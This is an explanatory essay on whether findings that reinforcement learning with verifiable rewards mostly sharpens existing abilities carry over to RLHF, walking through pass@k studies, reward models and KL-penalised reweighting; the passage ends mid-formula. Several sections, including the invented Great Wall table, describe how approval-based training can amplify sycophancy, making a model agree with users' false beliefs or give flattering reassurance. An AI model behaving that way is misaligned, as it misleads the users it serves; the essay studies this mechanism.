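# Whether findings that reinforcement learning sharpens reasoning carry over to human-feedback training on social tasks

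## What are the two kinds of training, and what might carry over?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. In both, the model writes responses, and training makes the ones that score highly more likely. In RLVR, the score comes from checking each response with a program or against an answer key, which suits mathematics and code. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. Developers use RLHF mainly for open conversation, where nobody can write an answer key.

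Much of the recent debate about what reinforcement learning does to a language model concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that RLVR mostly helps models find on the first attempt solutions that their starting models would find given many attempts. If something similar holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a chatbot on human approval mainly selects among ways of treating people that the model had already learned from human writing. Whether it holds depends on which of several claims "similar" refers to, and those claims need different evidence.

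### From base model to reinforcement learning

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not trained further. All it reliably does is continue text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with the right answer, George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and what look like scraps of web pages, so a user would hardly call it a reply.

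Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model learns to imitate examples of good responses, written by people or another model, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses to a prompt instead of learning from an example answer. Each response receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make better-scoring responses more probable and worse-scoring ones less so. Lambert writes that SFT teaches a specific response, while RLHF teaches what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid. Only responses that the model samples can earn a reward directly, so it is plausible that this training mostly changes how often the model gives responses it could already produce. That isn't certain, because each update changes the model that writes the next batch, and many small updates can add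 up to a large change.

The starting model is the model a training run begins from, and it is not always a base model. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with their base models, but for code and visual reasoning they compared them with models that had already been fine-tuned. RLHF also normally begins after SFT, so comparing a finished chatbot with its base model measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF.

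### A mathematics problem under RLVR

A model might be asked "What is the sum of the first twenty odd numbers?", usually with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. It might write eight responses, three of which end in the correct answer, 400. A short program called a verifier extracts each final answer and compares it with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the verifier would run the code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then makes the three correct responses more likely and the other five less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, does this by comparing each score with an estimate of the model's usual score, and it limits how much a single update can change the model.

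The verifier in this example doesn't check the reasoning. One response might add the first number to the last, 1 + 39, and multiply by ten. Another might mistake the last number for 41, subtract 1 instead of adding it, and also multiply by ten. Both get 400 and score 1. So even here the score is a stand-in for good reasoning. It is a close one, though, because a wrong answer such as 380 fails however persuasive the response is.

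*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR under that name as a final stage of fine-tuning. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, credits the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with popularizing it in 2025.

### A request for advice under RLHF

Lambert's textbook gives a conversational example in which a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply acknowledges the stress, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two main points, and resting. Both give much the same practical advice. We could add a third reply that assures the user they are a natural speaker and need not prepare at all. No program can check which of the three is best, because that depends on the person and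 partly on how the presentation goes.

RLHF gets its score from people's comparisons instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out what became the standard method. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked responses from the models. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which gave between six and 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y).

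The link between the pairs and the number is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. Equal rewards correspond to an even split between the raters. If 73% of them prefer the warm reply to the blunt one, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1; if 99% do, it is about 4.6. Adding ten points to every response's reward would change nothing, because only the differences matter. The reward therefore measures how consistently people prefer a reply, not necessarily how much good it does, so a slight improvement that almost everyone notices can raise the reward more than a large one that divides the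 raters.

Once the reward model exists, people no longer judge the replies. The model in training writes a new reply to the panicking user, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm uses the score to update the model that wrote the reply. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, without any human labels.

Such a score is an imperfect measure of good advice. The rater is not the person with the presentation, and judges the reply on how it reads, before anyone has acted on it. In the InstructGPT work, raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values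 in general. Lambert notes that by 2026 much of the feedback came from AI systems instead of humans.

Because the reward model is imperfect, RLHF normally adds a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The KL term is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_start(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x and π_start(y|x) is the same for the starting model. A response whose probability has doubled contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to that average. A larger weight β on this term keeps the model closer to its starting point and reduces the influence of the reward. (Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by Shapira, Benadè and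 Procaccia (2026), use β for the inverse, so a larger β gives the reward more influence.) The penalty would be infinite if the trained model gave any probability to a response that had zero probability under the starting model. In the ideal solution, training only multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

Many experiments leave out the penalty, which is optional in RLVR. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) set its coefficient β to zero in all their runs, including those with a reward model. An argument that depends on the penalty does not necessarily apply to such runs.

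### Pass@k, sharpening and expansion

Researchers test whether training has added anything by giving both models many attempts at the same problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, so its average pass@1 is 6%. Given 100 attempts, it almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, for an average pass@100 of 93%. Training then raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers it on B to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 30%, so the trained model does much better with a single attempt, but pass@100 drops to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

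In practice nobody knows p. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include at least one correct answer: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their model Codex, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Training could therefore raise the single-sample score a great deal without adding any new ability.

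Sharpening means that single-attempt success improves, while success with many attempts improves little, stays the same, or falls. Expansion means that success with many attempts improves too. The invented example above is sharpening. If it had included a problem C that the starting model solved once in a million attempts and the trained model once in ten, pass@100 on C would have risen from roughly zero to nearly 100%, which would be expansion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@256, but it added guidance from a teacher to the reinforcement learning, so the gains cannot be attributed to reward alone.

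With enough attempts, a model will guess a numerical answer, and pass@k counts that as a success, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning by hand. They also concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an enormous number of attempts. Pass@k therefore measures only what a model can do within a set number of attempts, up to about a thousand in their case. It also requires someone who can mark each answer right or wrong, and the three replies to the panicking user have no such judge.

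"Sharpening" also has a stricter meaning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use it for any process that tilts a model towards responses it is more certain about, without outside feedback. In the simplest version, the reward is the log-probability that the model already assigns to a response. If the model's most likely response to the odd-numbers question is wrong, this kind of sharpening entrenches the error, whereas RLVR would push towards the correct answer, 400, even if only one response in eight reached it. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has simply become more confident in the responses that were already most likely.

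### Four claims inside the word "transfer"

When someone says that the reasoning results transfer to RLHF, they may mean any of these:

1. Training shifts probability among responses that the starting model could already give (reweighting).
2. Training adds little that many samples from the starting model would not reach (limited reach).
3. What grows is what the reward was meant to measure (the intended target).
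4. Gains in one domain appear in the other (cross-domain gains).

Reweighting and limited reach are easy to confuse. A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so in a weak sense almost any change is reweighting. As Problem C shows, training can raise a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten. That solution was already within the starting model's range, but for practical purposes the trained model has a new ability. Limited reach is the claim that experiments can test, and pass@k was designed for questions of that kind.

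Training could succeed at reweighting replies that were already well within the starting model's reach, yet make the model more flattering instead of better at the intended task. This risk is smaller with a verifier. Shapira and colleagues argue that a biased reward in a verifiable task is best seen as a mistake in specifying the verifier, whereas in preference training it reflects what the raters favoured. If raters prefer the reply that calls the user a natural speaker, an accurate reward model will also score it higher.

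Evidence for cross-domain gains is the easiest to find, but it does not establish that the other findings carry over. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 chat prompts with a reward model, and its score on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. RLVR on mathematics prompts raised the same model's score to 79.8%. A score based on one answer per problem would rise whether chat training had made old solutions more likely or produced new ones, so this result cannot show whether reweighting or limited reach carries over. It also does not show whether the reward matches the intended target in conversation. A reward model may well have learned something about correct reasoning, as Yin and colleagues suggest, and still score reassurance too highly when someone asks for advice. Conversely, both kinds of training could work purely by reweighting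 and still bring no benefit outside their own domains.

The answer matters because base models learn to continue all kinds of human writing, including much that is patient, candid or consoling and much that is flattering or manipulative. If RLHF only reweights the responses a base model can already produce, humane dispositions learned from that text might survive. But reweighting can also make a response so rare that no user ever sees it, so those dispositions would prevail only if the reward favoured the behaviour it was meant to favour.

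Lambert holds a general version of the view behind this hope. Under his "elicitation theory", training after pretraining draws out and amplifies valuable behaviour that the base model already has. But he now expects the theory to hold only for lighter training, because frontier developers spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. Evidence from a small model after a few hours of training may therefore be a poor guide to the chatbots most people use.

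## What do the math and code experiments show?

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k curves of models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Most of the RLVR versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had trained them on school and competition mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. It used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. Yue and colleagues tested the models on six sets of problems, drawing 128 answers per problem for most sets and 1,024 for the two smallest. One of those two was AIME 2024, which has 30 questions from a demanding American school competition.

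On every problem set, the RLVR model solved more problems than its base model when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base model improved faster and overtook the RLVR model somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. Two other RLVR models, known for strong AIME results, led their base models by nearly 30% with one attempt but fell behind as k grew. The results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

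The RLVR models also solved almost no problems that their base models had not solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of programming problems, the RLVR model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those. For only two problems, Yue and colleagues measured how likely the base model was to write the RLVR model's solutions. Those solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write.

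Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. Another 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@256 first rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and later fell to 95.4%, though one point on that set is only five problems. The choice of algorithm made little difference to pass@256, which ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% on the 821 problems across six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

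A comparison with distillation suggests that the measure itself doesn't prevent training from raising the curve at large k. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, here DeepSeek R1, and the distilled model stayed above its base model at every k. Lower variety doesn't explain the whole loss either. When Yue and colleagues made the RLVR model's sampling more random, to match the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell behind. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which is odd because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point.

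### How firm are the crossings?

A crossing on a graph can be an accident of which problems were on the test and which answers the models happened to produce. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, developed a way to tell accidents from real crossings. The starting point is the difference between the two curves on the same problems:

D(k) = pass@k after RLVR − pass@k before RLVR.

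Neighbouring values of D(k) are nearly the same because they come from the same answers. A long stretch of the curve below zero may therefore reflect a single chance error, and error bars drawn separately at each k don't account for this. Yang simulates 4,000 variants of the test. In each variant, every problem gets a random weight that stays the same at every k, which preserves the correlation between errors at different k. The spread of the simulated curves gives a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

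Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, using fresh answers to 1,000 problems. Only one model met the criterion, and only narrowly. The top of its band fell below zero from k = 114, by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the result did not hold after a correction for testing several models. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had relied on. All four curves appeared to cross between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings failed the test, and the fourth belonged to the model that narrowly passed.

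The crossings could still be real. Yang estimates that for one of the nine, ProRL-1.5B, a test of this size had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one observed, and that a reliable test would need about 8,000 problems. Sampling more answers to the same 1,000 problems would help much less, because the main uncertainty comes from which problems are on the test. Half of Yang's problems were from MATH500, but the other half came from a source that Yue and colleagues had not used, and Yang allowed these models shorter responses. Four curves that all bend the same way are some evidence of a real effect, but the effect at large k is small, and the evidence for any single model is weaker than it looks on its graph.

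The limit on response length strongly affected the results. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and models before RLVR tend to ramble. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the starting model's responses and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's were cut off, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they crossed, but without statistical support. At 32,000, where the shares cut off fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, the crossing was statistically supported. The shorter limits had hidden the starting model's strength at large k. A short limit can also bias the comparison against RLVR models. On programming problems with a limit of only 2,000 tokens, the RLVR models were cut off more often than their starting models and scored lower at every k, though with 8,000 tokens they had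 scored higher on the first attempt and shown no statistically supported loss.

Yang's cleanest test therefore allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. It used 1,060 competition problems, none in DeepScaleR's training data. Yang fixed the analysis method before sampling 128 answers per problem from each model. The four RLVR models started from small Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1.

| RLVR model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossing? |
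|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and k = 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So some crossings are real, but they are not universal. These results do not establish that larger models avoid them, because the four models also differ in training data and method, and Yue and colleagues reported their largest gap at 32 billion parameters. A loss in the 7-billion-parameter models might also appear beyond 128 attempts.

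### The problems that get worse

At k = 128, the difference between the curves equals the number of problems that only the RLVR model solved, minus the number that only the starting model solved, divided by the total number of problems. In both of the 1.5-billion-parameter pairs, 33 of the 1,060 problems (3.1%) went from at least one success to none. Yang calls these problems locked. The reported differences imply that about a dozen problems in each pair went from no successes to at least one. Both models or neither solved the rest, so the whole loss comes from a few dozen problems.

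Yang reports that the crossings disappear when the locked problems are removed. At k = 128 this was almost inevitable, because removing those problems eliminates every loss and keeps every gain. As a check, Yang instead removed 33 of the hardest problems the starting model had solved, chosen without looking at the RLVR results, and the crossings remained. This check is more informative because it shows that the loss isn't spread evenly over the hard problems.

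Training can have opposite effects on equally difficult problems. Before ProRL's training, the model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterward, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Yang split each set of answers in half and found the same pattern in both halves, so the difference was not due to luck.

The ideal solution from the previous section would not produce this result either. With rewards of 1 and 0, the factor exp(r/β) multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every problem. Two problems with equal chances of success before training should therefore have equal chances afterwards, and none should get worse. Training with a finite number of samples evidently has another effect as well.

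Yang's explanation is that training also strengthens whatever responses the model was already likely to give, regardless of the reward. This is close to Huang and colleagues' stricter sense of sharpening. A wrong answer can become dominant if most of the model's wrong responses share it, whereas scattered wrong answers each gain little. GRPO's sampling procedure does little to prevent this. When a problem has a 1% success rate and GRPO draws eight responses, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. The group then contains no correct response to reinforce, while updates from other problems continue to change the model.

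The wrong answers fit this account. On the locked problems, more than 99% of the responses reached a properly formatted final answer, so the length limit and formatting did not cause the failures. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses in the two 1.5-billion-parameter pairs, compared with 32% on problems of similar difficulty that had not locked. In about half the cases, it was the starting model's most common mistake. On one problem whose correct answer is 179/250, the RLVR model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 responses. It sometimes wrote the step that leads to the correct answer and then abandoned it.

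Yang also tried to get the RLVR model to solve nine problems it kept failing in a ProRL test with the shorter limit of 16,000 tokens, by giving it the opening of a correct solution written by its starting model. Openings of 128 tokens never led to a correct answer, and openings of 4,096 tokens did so only 17% of the time.

Some of the apparent locking is due to chance, though. Yang looked at 27 problems that the starting model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR failed to solve 59% of them, and ProRL failed to solve 44%. But a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 would fail every attempt in a repeat test 37% of the time, even with no training in between. Longer sampling gives better evidence. Of 22 problems that appeared locked in the shorter-limit ProRL test, 13 still had no success after 4,352 attempts each. The model still solved the other nine, but very rarely.

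The average hard problem improved after RLVR. Among the 27 problems, those that did not lock typically had a success rate about seven times as high as before. In Yang's data, most problems improve but a small minority fails completely, and pass@k at large k is especially sensitive to complete failure. A crossing therefore need not mean that training improves performance on easy problems by worsening it on hard problems in general.

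### Controlled runs measured to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so Yang trained five models from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems, using different group sizes and KL penalties, and the fifth with SFT on the 1,405 of those problems that had written solutions. Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems. Each model then made 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

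With one attempt, a typical GRPO model gained 23 points and the SFT model gained 12. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. Only one of these four crossings passed Yang's full test, and at 4,096 attempts the uncertainty band for each GRPO model's gap from the base model included zero. The SFT model had a statistically significant lead over the base model at every number of attempts and finished 24 problems ahead.

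GRPO also narrowed the range of answers more than SFT did. In 256 attempts at a problem, the base model gave 18 different final answers on average, the SFT model nearly nine, and the GRPO models about four. Changing the GRPO group size from 4 to 16, or weakening the KL penalty tenfold, made little difference to how training changed success on easier and harder problems.

Because the base model and the pool of training problems were the same, this is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can sharpen a model's existing abilities in a setting where imitation expands them. But the loss at large k was only 17 problems in 3,000, or less than 0.6 percentage points, while the first-attempt gain was roughly 40 times as large. The run was also short, at 100 updates, and Yang notes that DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps.

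### When success with many attempts rises

Other experiments have found expansion. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning to these copies, either directly or after SFT, and tested them mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Direct reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt accuracy of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly.

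Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening arises only when reinforcement learning follows SFT. They argue that SFT has already shown the model worked solutions to the same questions, so there is little left to discover during reinforcement learning. Their conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no SFT stage, and neither did Yang's four GRPO models, yet both sets of curves crossed. Yang's 7-billion-parameter models did start from distilled models, which have been through a form of SFT, but showed no supported loss.

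The results disagree partly because the studies allowed different numbers of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. Yang's GRPO models were still ahead of their base model at 32 and fell behind only near 200, so a test that ended at 32 would have shown expansion there too. The choice of baseline also matters. In the SFT-first runs, reinforcement learning lost a little of what SFT had gained, so the same finished model can look sharpened compared with its SFT version and expanded compared with the original base model. The results from the earliest copies are also somewhat selective, because some of those runs failed to improve and Bansal and colleagues report the ones that worked.

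On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning helped less. A model four times as large started from a higher level but gained no more from the training. The most useful result may be that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gains. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore seem to depend on the skills the model already has.

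Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, could control those skills completely. They trained very small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four ranges, the easiest with seven to ten operations and the hardest with 17 to 20. A solution counted as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, which excluded lucky guesses.

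On problems of the kind covered in pretraining, every version of the training raised pass@1 but none raised pass@128. Given many attempts, the base model could also solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@128 both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence," where problems are hard enough to leave something to learn but not so hard that no attempt earns a reward.

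They ran a similar experiment with unfamiliar settings, such as a school in place of a zoo. When simple problems in the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill to that setting. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations. These gains look like new ability by any practical standard, but they still built on something already in the starting model.

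Evidence from larger systems is less controlled. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model without any human-written solutions. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve a wider range of problems, and a long "sharpening" phase, in which it becomes more reliable within that range. Discovery, as they describe it, is partly reweighting, because the base model rarely writes out its reasoning step by step and the first stage of training is designed to amplify the improbable tokens that begin such reasoning. Training also included a round of SFT on the model's own shortened solutions, so reinforcement learning was not the only influence.

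*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) studies tasks that are harder to check. Its agent answers questions by searching large collections of documents over many steps, and in one task it writes a report that combines findings from biomedical papers. An answer's score depends on how many of the required facts it contains. When answers can be partly right, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the highest score among k attempts. The researchers trained the agent on two kinds of search task, report gains on four others, and argue that the training generalises beyond sharpening.

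Unlike a model solving equations, the search agent brings in text that the starting model did not write with each search, and its next step builds on that text. Training can therefore teach the agent to reach information that it would rarely have found before, even if it could already take each individual step. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model. *KARL* also used improved agents to generate new training questions, so a gain over the original model need not come from reward alone.

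### How the results fit together

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two camps studied different parts of the difficulty range. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and code well, so reinforcement learning has little to add there, but it covers artificial tasks less, which leaves room for expansion. This explains part of the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, which left little room to improve.

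But the difficulty of the training problems does not fully explain why pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, failed to rise. In the training runs by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved about 10% of the competition problems on the first attempt and 67% to 69% within 256. More than half of the problems therefore looked like the kind Zhang and colleagues recommend for training, which the model usually fails on a single attempt but solves eventually. About 30% remained unsolved, so pass@256 had room to rise, but training did not raise it.

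One possible reason is that the tasks are structured differently. In the artificial problems, a longer solution uses the same operations as a shorter one, so a model that becomes reliable at 12 steps has most of what it needs for 16. An unsolved competition problem may require an idea that the model could not learn by practicing on the others. Another possibility is that Qwen's pretraining covered mathematics much better than the scores suggest. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not know what text the model was trained on.

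The length of training may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In Ring-Zero, discovery came first and sharpening followed, which resembles the small rise and later fall on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' runs. This sequence would also explain why Bansal and colleagues saw expansion in barely trained base models, which had the most left to discover. But longer training did not simply restore what was lost, since ProRL trained for far more steps than Yang's own models and still showed a supported crossing.

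Much of the apparent contradiction disappears once we distinguish reweighting existing abilities from having limited reach. In these experiments, the abilities that training strengthened usually had some precursor in the starting model, and reinforcement learning failed when Zhang and colleagues removed the precursor. But training sometimes raised a negligible chance of success to a useful one, especially when easier successes led step by step to harder ones.

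### The finding that survives

When a starting model already succeeds at a task some of the time, RLVR mainly makes that success much more frequent. In Yang's clean and controlled tests, first-attempt scores rose by roughly 4 to 23 points, while scores at the largest number of attempts changed by about two points or less. The experiments contradict the stronger claims that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its starting point and that it always makes a model lose the ability to solve some problems.

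A second, less certain finding is that the training can narrow the range of answers a model gives and, on a small minority of problems, entrench a common mistake that the reward never favoured. The evidence comes mainly from small models and from one author's analysis, though that analysis includes controlled runs and repeated sampling.

Both parts could plausibly carry over to RLHF. A chatbot usually enters RLHF after SFT, when it can already write many kinds of reply to an ordinary request for advice. That is closer to the well-covered mathematics problems, where reweighting dominated, than to the artificial problems just beyond a model's reach. But the narrowing would be harder to detect, because there is no answer key for advice. A grader with a key can mark 89/125 wrong however often the model repeats it, but would have no such way to notice that a chatbot had come to give nearly everyone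 the same reassuring reply.

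## Does the mathematics of reweighting hold for a reward learned from people?

The proof that ideal training with a KL penalty reweights responses by exp(r/β) is short and assumes little about the reward.

For a single prompt, the objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_start(y)].

Now consider one particular candidate for π:

π*(y) = π_start(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

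Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_start(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_start cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar proof.

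The algebra requires only that each response y have a fixed number r(y) and that Z be finite. The number could come from an answer key, a reward model or even a random draw. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) states the objective for training with a verifier and remarks that any reward model could take the verifier's place. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the reweighting formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

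### One false belief, two rewards

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model corrects the claim in 50% of its replies, agrees in 30% and evades the point in 20%. Let β be 0.5, and treat each kind of reply as a single response. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reply | Before training | Verifier reward | After training on it | Approval reward | After training on it |
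|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Agrees | 0.30 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Evades | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

For the approval rewards, the factors exp(r/β) are 3.32, 7.39 and 2.23. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 1.66, 2.22 and 0.45, which add up to 4.32. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. In this example, the correction becomes less common even though raters like it better than the evasion. A reply loses probability whenever its factor is below the average, Z, even if raters think fairly well of it.

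When the reward comes from the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a rater prefers reply A to reply B. Ideal RLHF multiplies the starting ratio of the two replies' probabilities by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which is those odds raised to the power 1/β. When β is small, a mild preference among raters can therefore become nearly uniform behaviour in the model. The reward gap of 0.4 between agreeing and correcting means that about 60% of raters prefer agreement, or odds of 1.49 to 1. Training squares those odds if β is 0.5. If β is 0.1, it raises them to the tenth power, and the trained model agrees with the false belief 97% of the time.

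The formula also limits how much more likely training can make any one reply. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, no reply can become more than about 7.4 times as likely as before. At β = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million times, so the formula doesn't show that either kind of training has limited reach. In practice, though, the model must still sample a rare reply before that reply can be rewarded.

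### Correct answers tie, but liked answers rarely do

A verifier gives every correct response the same reward, so ideal RLVR leaves the ratios between the probabilities of correct responses unchanged. If a model can correctly add up the odd numbers by pairing them or by recalling a formula, and it uses pairing twice as often, it will still do so after training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its incorrect responses removed and the relative probabilities of its correct responses unchanged.

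A reward model gives almost every response a different score. Dymetman notes that when a single response has the highest reward, maximising the reward alone puts all the probability on that response. Suppose the starting model words its corrections gently half the time and bluntly half the time. Training with a verifier that checks only the fact would keep the two wordings equally common. Training with a reward model that scored the gentle wording at 0.9 and the blunt one at 0.3 would make the gentle one 3.3 times as common as the blunt one at β = 0.5, and would nearly eliminate the blunt one at β = 0.1.

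Developers may want that, since tone matters in conversation, but it changes what a loss of variety means. Yang found that RLVR had made some solvable problems unsolvable, which was a departure from the ideal solution. In RLHF, the ideal solution itself converges on one favoured reply as β falls, even if several others would have served the user just as well.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

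Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia extended the formula from single responses to kinds of behaviour. Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. After ideal training, the average of g is the starting model's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the average of g before training gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues, here in the notation where β weights the penalty:

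change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

We take the covariance over the starting model's responses to the prompt. Since Z is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a larger factor exp(r/β), on average, than other responses. The same holds for any other behaviour we can score, such as expressing warmth or recommending a doctor.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the change simplifies to

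p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

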